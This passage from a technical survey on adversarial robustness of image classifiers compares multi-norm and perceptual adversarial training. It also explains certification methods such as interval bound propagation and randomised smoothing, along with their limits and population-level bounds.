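| $\ell_\infty$ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

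MSD lost 2.7 points on $\ell_\infty$ compared with the network trained on that norm alone, and gained as much on $\ell_2$. With 1,000 test images, differences of this size could be due to chance. The drop on $\ell_\infty$ attacks was far larger on MNIST, from 90.3% accuracy for the $\ell_\infty$ network to 62.7% for MSD, which reached 58.4% union accuracy. The simpler strategies were also harder to tune. "Max" was ahead on MNIST but "avg" was ahead on CIFAR-10, where both did best when Maini and colleagues shrank the $\ell_2$ ball in training to a radius of 0.3.

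More recent gains are modest. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image to a suitable mix of expert sub-networks, reports 18.2% union accuracy over the three norms on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.2% for MSD. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it reports 39.7% compared with 35.8%.

The third norm may add less variety than it seems to. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, an $\ell_2$ attacker with radius $r$ can lower the margin by $r\|w\|_2$, while the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attackers can lower it by $\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty$ and $\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1$. Since $\|w\|_2^2 \le \|w\|_\infty\|w\|_1$,

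$$r\|w\|_2 \;\le\; \max\big(\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty,\; \varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1\big) \quad\text{whenever } r \le \sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}.$$

*RAMP* (2024) gives the common CIFAR-10 radii as 12 for $\ell_1$, 0.5 for $\ell_2$ and 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$. The square root of the product of the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ radii is 0.61. Since 0.5 is smaller than this, at least one of the other two attacks always harms a linear classifier as much as the $\ell_2$ attack does, if one ignores the limits on pixel values. Deep networks are not linear, but *RAMP* also observes that the main trade-off is between two of the three attacks.

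In a small leave-one-out experiment, Maini and colleagues dropped $\ell_2$ attacks from MSD training on MNIST, and accuracy under $\ell_2$ PGD fell by only 2%. The same calculation helps to interpret this result. The square root is $\sqrt{10 \times 0.3} \approx 1.73$ and the $\ell_2$ radius was 2, so the left-out attack was close to what the other two already covered. The researchers also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on random corruptions such as noise, blur and compression, which are less similar to the trained attacks. Accuracy was 82.7% for the $\ell_2$ network, 74.2% for MSD and 76.8% for "avg". These differences mostly follow accuracy on unaltered images, which was 7.5, 6.9 and 7.8 points higher respectively, so training on more norms gave no clear advantage here.

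### Weak attacks and mixed attacks

The $\ell_1$ row of the table shows how much measured accuracy depends on the attack used for testing. That network had 69.1% accuracy under $\ell_1$ PGD, the highest of the six, but 8.4% under the pointwise attack, which needs no gradients. An attack's strength can also depend on its implementation. One version of $\ell_\infty$ PGD left the $\ell_2$ network with 48.4% accuracy, and another left it with 28.5%.

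Tramèr and Boneh explained a similar failure on MNIST, where most pixels are exactly zero. Networks trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 0.3 learn first-layer filters that output zero until a pixel exceeds a threshold of 0.3. An $\ell_\infty$ attack cannot push a zero pixel over this threshold. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attack can, but the gradient is zero until the pixel crosses it, so PGD gets no signal to move the pixel. Networks trained on all three norms learned the same filters and appeared robust under gradient attacks. With gradient-free attacks included, the best union accuracy was 52.4%.

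Such failures can make the gap between training and test error look small, because an attack that finds no errors on either set shows no difference between them. They also complicate comparisons between papers. Maini and colleagues measured 65.2% union accuracy for their MNIST network when they imitated the earlier evaluation, and 58.4% for the same network with more attacks and ten random restarts. *RobustBench* reports that researchers had tested new attacks so often on the same few published networks that some attacks may have overfitted to them.

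Strong attacks on each listed set do not cover an attacker who mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker rotate and shift an image by part of the permitted amount and use the rest of the budget for $\ell_\infty$ noise. Accuracy of the "max" networks fell from 83.8% on the union to 62.6% on MNIST, and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ with $\ell_1$ noise lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points. This small drop fits the linear case, where a weighted mix of two additive perturbations changes the margin by the weighted average of their effects and so cannot do more damage than the stronger of the two. The argument does not apply to rotation, which is not additive noise.

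### Perceptual adversarial training

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained on one broad set of perturbations instead of a list of attacks. They defined the set by LPIPS distance, which is the Euclidean distance between a neural network's activations for the original and altered images, after normalising the activations in each layer. In a study with human participants, the distance computed with AlexNet, an older image network, had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. The training attack raises the loss, with a penalty for exceeding the permitted distance.

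The next table gives accuracies for ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10. The $\ell_2$ radius is 1, twice the usual value. The union includes the attacks in both norms, as well as StAdv, which shifts pixels, and Recolor, which changes colours. The last column gives accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack.

| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | Recolor | Union | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
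| $\ell_\infty$ only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| StAdv only | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Recolor only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All four, max | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual (AlexNet) | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

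Perceptual training achieves higher accuracy than "max" training on the union of the four attacks, although it trains on none of them and takes about a quarter of the time. Its accuracy is 20 points lower on $\ell_\infty$, 14 lower on $\ell_2$ and 12 lower on unaltered images, each compared with "max" training or the network trained on that norm. It is more accurate against StAdv than the network trained on StAdv. On ImageNet-100, a version that measures LPIPS with the network being trained reached 32.5% union accuracy over five attacks, compared with 12.3% for $\ell_2$ training.

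The four attacks are nominally new, but most of their perturbations probably lie inside the perceptual set. On ImageNet-100, nearly every image on which an $\ell_2$ or StAdv attack succeeded was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. These attacks are therefore closer to foreseen than unforeseen under the definitions in the first section. Containment alone would guarantee little, because accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack is only 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. The training still improves robustness to the narrower attacks, although it mostly fails on its own perturbation set.

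### Attacks left out of training

A harder test uses attacks that resemble the training perturbations less. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces such a test suite for ImageNet and reports that existing defences gave little robustness to it. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) compares 16 published defences on CIFAR-10 under nine attack types at 20 strengths each. The attacks include perturbations bounded in the three norms, which many of the defences had been trained on, and elastic distortions, which none had been trained on.

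A defence's score on each of the 180 attacks is its accuracy divided by that of a ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack, multiplied by 100. The best average score was 67.76. The highest worst-case score, meaning a defence's score on the attack it handled worst, was 3.30. Even for that defence, accuracy on at least one attack was therefore about a thirtieth of what direct training can achieve, and well below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Union accuracy would be lower still, because different attacks cause errors on different images. Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to defend against, with best average scores of 38.48 on elastic distortions and 50.35 on StAdv.

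The 2025 work on continual training by Dai and colleagues shows more clearly what each added attack does. They started with an $\ell_2$-trained Wide ResNet and fine-tuned it for ten passes over the data each time they introduced a new attack. In the version below, they trained on the worst of all attacks known so far. Italics mark attacks not yet used in training.

| Trained attacks | Unaltered | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | $\ell_\infty$ | Recolor | Union of all four |
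|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 91.2% | 69.7% | *2.1%* | *28.4%* | *44.9%* | 1.2% |
| $\ell_2$, StAdv | 83.7% | 57.1% | 58.7% | *12.5%* | *49.0%* | 12.4% |
| $\ell_2$, StAdv, $\ell_\infty$ | 83.2% | 65.6% | 56.7% | 36.9% | *65.7%* | 34.8% |
| All four | 83.6% | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 36.0% |

Adding StAdv more than halved accuracy on the left-out $\ell_\infty$ attack and lowered accuracy by 12.6 points on the $\ell_2$ attack, which was still in training. Training on more kinds of perturbation can therefore make a network weaker against a kind it has not trained on. Adding $\ell_\infty$, however, raised accuracy on Recolor by 16.7 points before the network had trained on Recolor. Training on Recolor itself added only another 3.6 points. A likely reason is that $\ell_\infty$ and Recolor both alter pixel values across the image, while StAdv moves pixels around. The effect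 of adding an attack depends on which attacks the network already resists, so the number of attack types is a poor measure of diversity.

Regularisation also raises this method's accuracy without adding attacks to training. With a penalty on how far perturbations move the class scores, the $\ell_2$-trained network had 31.3% union accuracy over the four attacks, not far below the 36.0% of the network trained on all four. The 31.3% figure could be too high, because the StAdv and Recolor tests used only 20 search steps, and stronger searches have found much lower Recolor accuracy in other networks.

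In the 12-attack test from the previous section, which included eight attacks from the suite by Kang and colleagues, the $\ell_2$-trained network without a penalty had an average accuracy of 44.3%. Its accuracy ranged from 80.3% on simulated glitches to 15.0% on pixelation and 0.8% on StAdv. It was more accurate on glitches than on the $\ell_2$ attack used in training, probably because the glitches were a mild attack at that strength. Its union accuracy was 0.1%, compared with 1.2% over four attacks for the similar network in the table. Adding attacks to a list cannot raise union accuracy, so union accuracy over any finite list is only an upper limit on accuracy against an attacker who can also use other attacks.

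### Radius, computation and training images

Covering more perturbation types usually also changes other things, such as the radius. In the previous section's experiments, perceptual training had only 2.1% union accuracy at half the LPIPS radius, so most of the 27.8% came from enlarging a single perturbation set.

More attacks also mean more computation, but this does not always pay off. Dai and colleagues trained networks from scratch on the same four attacks as in the table above, and report these results for CIFAR-10:

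| Strategy | Average accuracy | Union accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 hours |
| Avg | 54.5% | 30.4% | 51.6 hours |
| One random attack per batch | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 hours |
| Continual training with the penalty | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 hours |

Random choice matched "avg" in a quarter of the time, so running every attack on every image gained nothing unless training also focused on the worst one. Laidlaw and colleagues had found random choice much worse, with 0.7% union accuracy against 14.7% for "avg". They used an $\ell_2$ ball twice as large and a different network, so neither result shows which strategy is better in general. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes an intermediate approach that picks one attack at a time but favours the attacks the network is least robust to. Continual training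 did better than training from scratch on CIFAR-10, but worse on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class version of ImageNet.

Larger networks and longer training gave mixed results in *MultiRobustBench*. With perceptual training, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which suggests that the larger networks overfit to the trained attack. Over the course of training, the average score generally rose while the worst-case score fell. Elastic distortions accounted for the fall, which a developer tracking only the average would have missed.

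The top three entries by average score are all Wide ResNets of the same size, so they allow a rough comparison between adding attacks and adding images.

| Trained attacks | Additional images | Unaltered accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ | none | 81.5% | 63.54 |
| $\ell_2$ | 1 million generated | 91.8% | 65.44 |
| $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ | unlabelled, via self-training | 88.9% | 67.76 |

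On the leaderboard, a model trained on one attack type with a million generated images scored slightly higher than a model trained on three attack types without them. The two models also used different training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the images. Dai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test, training ResNet-18s by the perceptual method with and without a million generated images. The images significantly raised both accuracy on unaltered images and the average score, which reached 69.14. They describe this score as higher than any leaderboard entry. However, they used weaker norm attacks to save time, and they say that such scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard.

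The worst-case score hardly changed with the additional images. This would be expected if they mainly reduce the sample gap, because new images attacked in the old way provide little information about a kind of perturbation missing from training. More images do help when training and testing use the same norms. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) trained on $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks together and found that both ordinary and robust test error fell as the number of training images grew from 1,000 to several thousand. Jin and colleagues also report higher union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two sets of radii after adding their penalty on weight correlations to an existing multi-norm method, with no new attack type.

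## What a certificate for a single input guarantees

A certificate for a single image is a proof that the prediction is the same at every point of a stated perturbation set around that image, whereas tests give only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

Verifiers are programs that look for such proofs. A complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recall in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Practical methods therefore sometimes fail to certify a robust input.

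### Propagating bounds through the layers

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in the network with an interval that contains all the values an attacker could give it. Take an image with two pixels, both 0.5, and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1, so that each pixel can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The network computes $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$, replaces negative values by zero, and predicts the first class if

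$$m = a - 3\max(0, b)$$

is positive. The interval for $a$ is $[0.8, 1.2]$. The interval for $b$ is $[-0.2, 0.2]$, which becomes $[0, 0.2]$ once negative values are set to zero. The lowest $m$ compatible with these intervals is $0.8 - 3 \times 0.2 = 0.2$. This is positive, so no permitted change alters the prediction.

If the weight is 4.5 instead of 3, the same calculation gives $-0.1$ and IBP cannot certify the image, although the prediction is still constant. IBP combines $a = 0.8$, which requires both pixels to be 0.4, with $b = 0.2$, which requires $x_1 = 0.6$, and no image satisfies both conditions. Because IBP ignores such dependencies, its bounds tend to get looser from layer to layer.

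Branch-and-bound verifiers recover some of the lost information by splitting the problem into cases. When $b \le 0$, $m$ equals $a$ and is at least 0.8. When $b > 0$, $m = -3.5x_1 + 5.5x_2$, which is at least $-2.1 + 2.2 = 0.1$ over all permitted pixels. So $m$ is always positive, which IBP failed to prove. A neuron needs such a split only if it is "unstable", meaning that its interval contains both positive and negative values. Fifty unstable neurons produce up to $2^{50}$ cases, or about $10^{15}$, so verifiers discard cases early where they can and stop at a time limit.

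Adversarially trained networks are usually too hard for a verifier to certify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained one on CIFAR-10 with radius 8/255. It had 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a verifier given up to 600 seconds per image certified none of the first 500 test images.

Certified training makes verification easier by minimising the loss at the worst scores IBP allows. This loss is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, while the loss at a PGD perturbation is a lower bound. Several recent methods mix the two, for instance as $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha L_{\text{IBP}}$. Training with loose intervals often gives higher certified accuracy than training with tighter bounds. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović and Balunović, 2021) attributes this to the continuity and sensitivity of the bounds, which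 affect how easily training can minimise them.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines IBP with a "teacher", an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. The certified "student" learns to match its output on an attacked image to the teacher's output on the unaltered image. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

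| Network | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

For each teacher, the verifier failed on all of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds allowed per image. Certified accuracy counts only images that are both correctly classified and certified, so true robust accuracy on the test images lies between the values in the last two columns. For the student at 8/255, these values differ by 0.85 points, so AutoAttack's attack gap is at most 0.85 points. For the teacher, true robust accuracy could be almost anywhere from 0 to 42%.

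A Lipschitz certificate bounds the network's sensitivity with one number, $L$, such that changing the input by a Euclidean distance $t$ moves the vector of class scores by at most $Lt$. If the top score exceeds the next by $m$, the prediction is constant within a Euclidean distance of $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$ from the input. With $L = 1$ and $m = 0.2$, this radius is 0.141, or 36/255, a common benchmark radius. Multiplying the norms of an ordinary network's layers gives an $L$ far too large to be useful (see the section on uniform convergence). Designers therefore build networks from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, so that $L = 1$ by construction and computing a certificate takes only one pass through the network.

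### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a vote instead of a network. A base classifier $f$ labels copies of the image, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every coordinate. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give to such a copy. Suppose that this class has probability at least $p_A$ and every other class has probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation of Euclidean length less than

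$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice one sets $p_B = 1 - p_A$, and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$,

$$R = 0.25 \times 2.326 \approx 0.58.$$

An attacker who moves the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. We know only that $f$ assigns the top class to at least 99% of the original cloud. In the worst case, the remaining 1% all lies on the side towards which the attacker moves, behind a flat boundary 2.326 standard deviations from the image. A shift of 0.5, or two standard deviations, leaves the boundary 0.326 standard deviations away, and the top class still wins 63% of the votes. At 0.58 the boundary reaches the centre of the cloud and the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other $f$ with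 the same probabilities does worse, and that the radius is the best possible from this information, because any longer perturbation changes the vote for some $f$ with these probabilities.

Accuracy on random perturbations can hide a complete failure under attack. Smoothing avoids this problem because it certifies only the vote $g$; $f$ itself may misclassify a point very close to the image. The certified radius $R$ is also small compared with the noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ has a typical length of 13.9, about 24 times $R$.

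Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certificate is statistical. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower confidence bound $p_A$ on its probability, with failure probability $\alpha = 0.001$. If about 99.1% of the new copies receive that class, $p_A = 0.99$. An unlucky noise sample can make the reported radius invalid, with probability at most 0.1%. This is not an attacker's chance of success. Over 10,000 certified images, up to ten radii may be invalid on average.

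The sample size also caps the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, $p_A$ is $0.001^{1/100000} \approx 0.99993$, so $R$ cannot exceed $3.81\sigma$, or 0.95 for $\sigma = 0.25$. More noise raises this cap but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, smoothing with $\sigma = 0.25$ gave 67% ordinary accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, ordinary accuracy was 44% and certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3.

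Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. Predicting without certifying can use far fewer copies, and the system abstains when the vote is close. An attacker within the certified radius cannot change $g$'s answer, but can make the system abstain often by pushing the vote towards a tie.

### Covering one perturbation set with another

The radius of 0.58 limits the Euclidean length of a change. A change of $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate has length $\varepsilon\sqrt D$, so the largest $\ell_\infty$ ball inside the certified set has radius

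$$\frac{R}{\sqrt D} = \frac{0.58}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.0105 \approx \frac{2.7}{255}.$$

This is a third of the usual 8/255. The certificate covers a second perturbation set only if that set lies inside the first.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of certified defences, give the general rule. A certificate of radius $r$ in the $\ell_p$ norm covers the $\ell_q$ ball of radius $\min(1, D^{1/q-1/p})\,r$ and no larger one. For CIFAR-10 images this gives:

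| Certificate | Largest $\ell_1$ ball covered | Largest $\ell_2$ ball covered | Largest $\ell_\infty$ ball covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, radius 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 2.7/255 |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

An $\ell_\infty$ certificate at the usual radius guarantees robustness to $\ell_2$ perturbations only up to a sixteenth of the usual $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, because an $\ell_2$ attacker can put the whole perturbation on one coordinate.

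To cover the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255 by smoothing, $R$ must be 1.74. With $\sigma = 0.25$, this would take about four trillion noisy copies, all assigned the same class. With $\sigma = 0.5$, about 27,000 would be enough, but $f$ would have to classify much noisier images correctly. The conversion is even less favourable for ImageNet images with 224 × 224 pixels, where a radius of 0.58 covers an $\ell_\infty$ change of only 0.4/255. However, Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable under more noise. If $\sigma$ can grow in proportion to the image's side length, the $\ell_\infty$ radius stays the same.

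Perturbations outside the certified set can be harmless. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes a Lipschitz network with 42.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 108/255, or 0.424. An $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 2/255 extends slightly further, to an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.435, so inclusion guarantees at most 42.5% accuracy on that ball. Measured accuracy under attack was 68.8%. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, measured accuracy fell to 21.0%, although the same network had 70.6% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255. These last two results are compatible because most of the $\ell_\infty$ ball lies outside the certified $\ell_2$ ball.

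### Rotations and shifted data

Rotating an image moves edges across many pixels. If this changes the pixel values by a root mean square of 0.1, the change has a Euclidean length of 5.5, more than nine times the radius in the example. A certificate for rotations must therefore explicitly include them in its perturbation set.

Smoothing can certify rotations by adding the noise to the angle instead of the pixels. The classifier votes over copies of the image rotated by random angles, and the formula for $R$ gives a radius in degrees. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees and $p_A = 0.99$, the vote is constant for rotations of up to 23 degrees. The proof requires that rotating by 5 degrees and then by 10 is the same as rotating by 15. Digital images violate this slightly because every rotation interpolates between pixels, so a valid certificate must also bound the interpolation error. *Reconcile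 Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites extensions of smoothing to rotations, translations and more general "semantic" transformations.

Pixel certificates can also cover a range of rotations if there are enough of them. In the earlier example, 61 copies were rotated in one-degree steps from −30 to 30 degrees. If each copy is certified with radius 0.58, the certificates cover the whole range provided that all copies receive the same label and every rotation in the range is within 0.58 of the nearest copy. Each certificate may fail with probability 0.1%, so the joint confidence is at least 93.9%. Neither method covers zooming, fog or a rotation of 40 degrees.

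Certificates for shifts of the data distribution limit how far images move on average. Suppose that a classifier labels a single noisy copy of each image, and that the new data arise from the old by moving images an average Euclidean distance $d$ without changing their correct labels. When one image moves a distance $t$, its two noise clouds still overlap, so the probability of a correct label falls by at most $2\Phi(t/2\sigma) - 1$. This function flattens as $t$ grows, so its average over images is at most its value at the average distance:

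$$\text{loss of accuracy} \;\le\; 2\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\Big) - 1.$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $d = 0.1$, accuracy falls by at most 16 percentage points, for example from 80% to 64%. This holds even if a few images move much further than 0.1, which a certificate with a fixed radius would not cover. At $d = 1$ the bound rises to 95 points, so a new camera that changes every pixel by 0.1 produces far too large a shift for the bound to be useful. Here too, the developer must specify the kind and size of the shift in advance.

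### Stable but possibly wrong predictions

A certificate guarantees that no attack, existing or future, can succeed within its perturbation set, because the proof covers every point in the set. For smoothing, this guarantee holds with the stated confidence. Each certificate applies to only one input, so bounding the error on untested images requires a further statistical argument, which the next section covers.

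A certificate also does not show that the prediction is right. Brau and colleagues write that a model that is confidently wrong at an image remains confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that assigns the same class with probability 0.75 to every input. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and two classes, smoothing would certify a radius of 0.17 around every image. This would be obvious on a test set, because certified accuracy excludes wrong answers. In deployment the correct labels are not available, so users see only the prediction and the radius.

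The system also computes the certificate for the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. Suppose the attacker moved the original image by a distance of 1 and this changed its predicted label. The altered image can still have a certified radius of 0.58, because the original lies outside the ball of that radius around the altered image. If the user knows that attackers can move images by at most 0.58, the original must lie inside the ball, so the smoothed classifier gives it the same label. The user then knows that the attack did not change the label, although the label may have been wrong from the start. Without a known limit on the attacker, as Cullen and colleagues stress, a certificate gives no information about whether someone has tampered with the image.

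### The price in accuracy

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2022) reported in *Certified Defences Hurt Generalisation* that certified defences had lower accuracy and lower measured robustness than adversarial training. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) compared four certified training methods with adversarial training, using AutoAttack to measure robustness. On CIFAR-10, even the best certified method had ordinary error up to 25 points higher and robust error up to 15 points higher than adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, the differences reached 35 and 20 points. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks on MNIST, however, the best certified method had lower robust error than adversarial training.

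To find out why, De Bartolomeis and colleagues restricted the attacker to a few random directions, where a line search can measure robust error without AutoAttack. With more directions, the perturbation set aligned more closely with the shortest path to the other class, and the disadvantage of certified training grew. On synthetic data made of two concentric spheres, this disadvantage reached 25 points of ordinary error and 45 of robust error. It also grew with larger radii and smaller distances between the classes. They suggest that all three conditions create more unstable neurons, for which the bounds are loose.

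The student and teacher networks of Melis and colleagues provide a more recent comparison. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, certification lowered ordinary accuracy by 9.5 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.0 points. At 8/255, the reductions were 19.9 and 5.3 points. The loss of measured robustness is much smaller than in the 2023 study, though the architectures differ. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the student was again slightly more robust than the teacher, by 0.8 points.

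The methods that achieve high certified accuracy differ considerably between perturbation sets. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) trained SortNet, a Lipschitz network suited to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with additional generated images. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) uses smoothing and reports higher certified accuracy than all the methods it is compared with.

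| Dataset and perturbation set | Method | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 | IBP with distillation (2026) | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | SortNet with generated images (2023) | 41.8% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 36/255 (0.14) | Lipschitz network (2025) | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.75 | Smoothing (2026) | 44.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 1/255 | IBP with distillation (2026) | 28.2% |
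| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ 1.5 | Smoothing (2026) | 32.7% |

At 8/255, the 2023 result is still well above the 35.8% that Melis and colleagues reached with a ReLU network. It is also close to the 42.0% that their adversarially trained teacher had under AutoAttack, a figure that is not guaranteed. Larger adversarially trained networks do better under AutoAttack. The ResNet-18 trained with TRADES in the benchmark quoted earlier had 49% accuracy.

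### Certificates and security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. They worry that people will hear "guaranteed" and neglect other protections, although the guarantee doesn't cover correctness or changes outside the set, such as rotations. They also warn that publishing the radius helps attackers narrow their search, and recommend showing it only to trusted users. They support these technical points with proofs and earlier attacks, but present no data on users to support their prediction that certificates will make people complacent.

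They also discuss two replies. The first is that a partial guarantee still improves security. They accept this but think that misleading presentation could outweigh the benefit. The second is that certification is still basic research for technical users, who understand its limits. They answer that non-technical decision-makers will rely on the results too.

Brau and colleagues defend certificates by comparing them with testing against known attacks, which provides no guarantee and has repeatedly made weak defences look robust. They accept that a certificate shows only stability, and add that no current method comes close to certifying correctness. This seems a fair answer to the criticism that certificates promise too little, since an adversarially trained network doesn't guarantee correct predictions either, but it doesn't address how vendors describe certificates to customers.

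Other researchers have tried to reduce the loss in accuracy. De Palma's distillation method raised ordinary accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 41.3% to 43.9% and certified accuracy from 26.5% to 27.6%. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled Lipschitz networks to between one and two billion parameters and report that certified accuracy kept improving with size. On ImageNet, they gained up to 8 points over earlier Lipschitz networks at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1. However, some of the reported progress may be due to uneven tuning. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained many certified methods under equal conditions. Almost all of them improved on their published results, but the advantage of the newer algorithms shrank considerably.

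Certified training may also be useful to developers who do not need certificates. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma and Durand (2024) tuned a certified training method for measured robustness rather than certified robustness. The method prevented catastrophic overfitting in training with one-step attacks and, in some settings, matched adversarial training with multi-step attacks.

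## Certified bounds for the whole data distribution

A certificate covers one image, but developers usually need to know how often a classifier will fail on images it has not yet received. A population certificate bounds the robust error over the whole data distribution, with a stated confidence. The simplest way to get one is to certify a random sample of new images and count the successes.

### Certifying a held-out sample

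Suppose a verifier certifies 60% of 10,000 fresh images, counting only those that the classifier also labels correctly. Each image is a trial that either succeeds or fails. Let $\hat p$ be the share of successes among $n$ images and $p$ the share over the whole distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p \ge \hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ the square root is 0.0122, so the classifier withstands every attack in the perturbation set on at least 58.8% of the distribution. The formula does not depend on the size of the network. There is no attack gap, because each success is a proof that covers all of $S(x)$. If the developer had instead counted images that survive PGD, the same calculation would only bound how often PGD succeeds on new images.

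In deployment, a system may certify an image that an attacker has already altered. The population bound also avoids this weakness, because the developer certifies clean images with known labels and the bound covers an attacker who starts from a clean image drawn from the same distribution.

*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) defines certified accuracy separately for each radius. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality is stronger than Hoeffding's because it gives the same margin of 1.2 points for all radii at once, so the developer can plot certified accuracy against the radius and lower the whole curve by 1.2 points.

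The guarantee requires the images to be independent draws from the distribution the classifier will face. If the 10,000 images are frames from 100 videos, they may carry little more information than 100 independent images, and the margin could be as large as 12 points. If 5% of future images come from a different source, the guarantee falls to $0.95 \times 58.8\% \approx 55.9\%$.

The second condition is that nobody used the sample to train or choose the model. However, choosing the best of $k$ finished models on the sample is allowed if $\ln(k/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the bound. The table shows the guaranteed accuracy when the certified share of the sample is 60%.

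| Held-out images | One model, fixed in advance | Best of 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47.8% | 37.7% |
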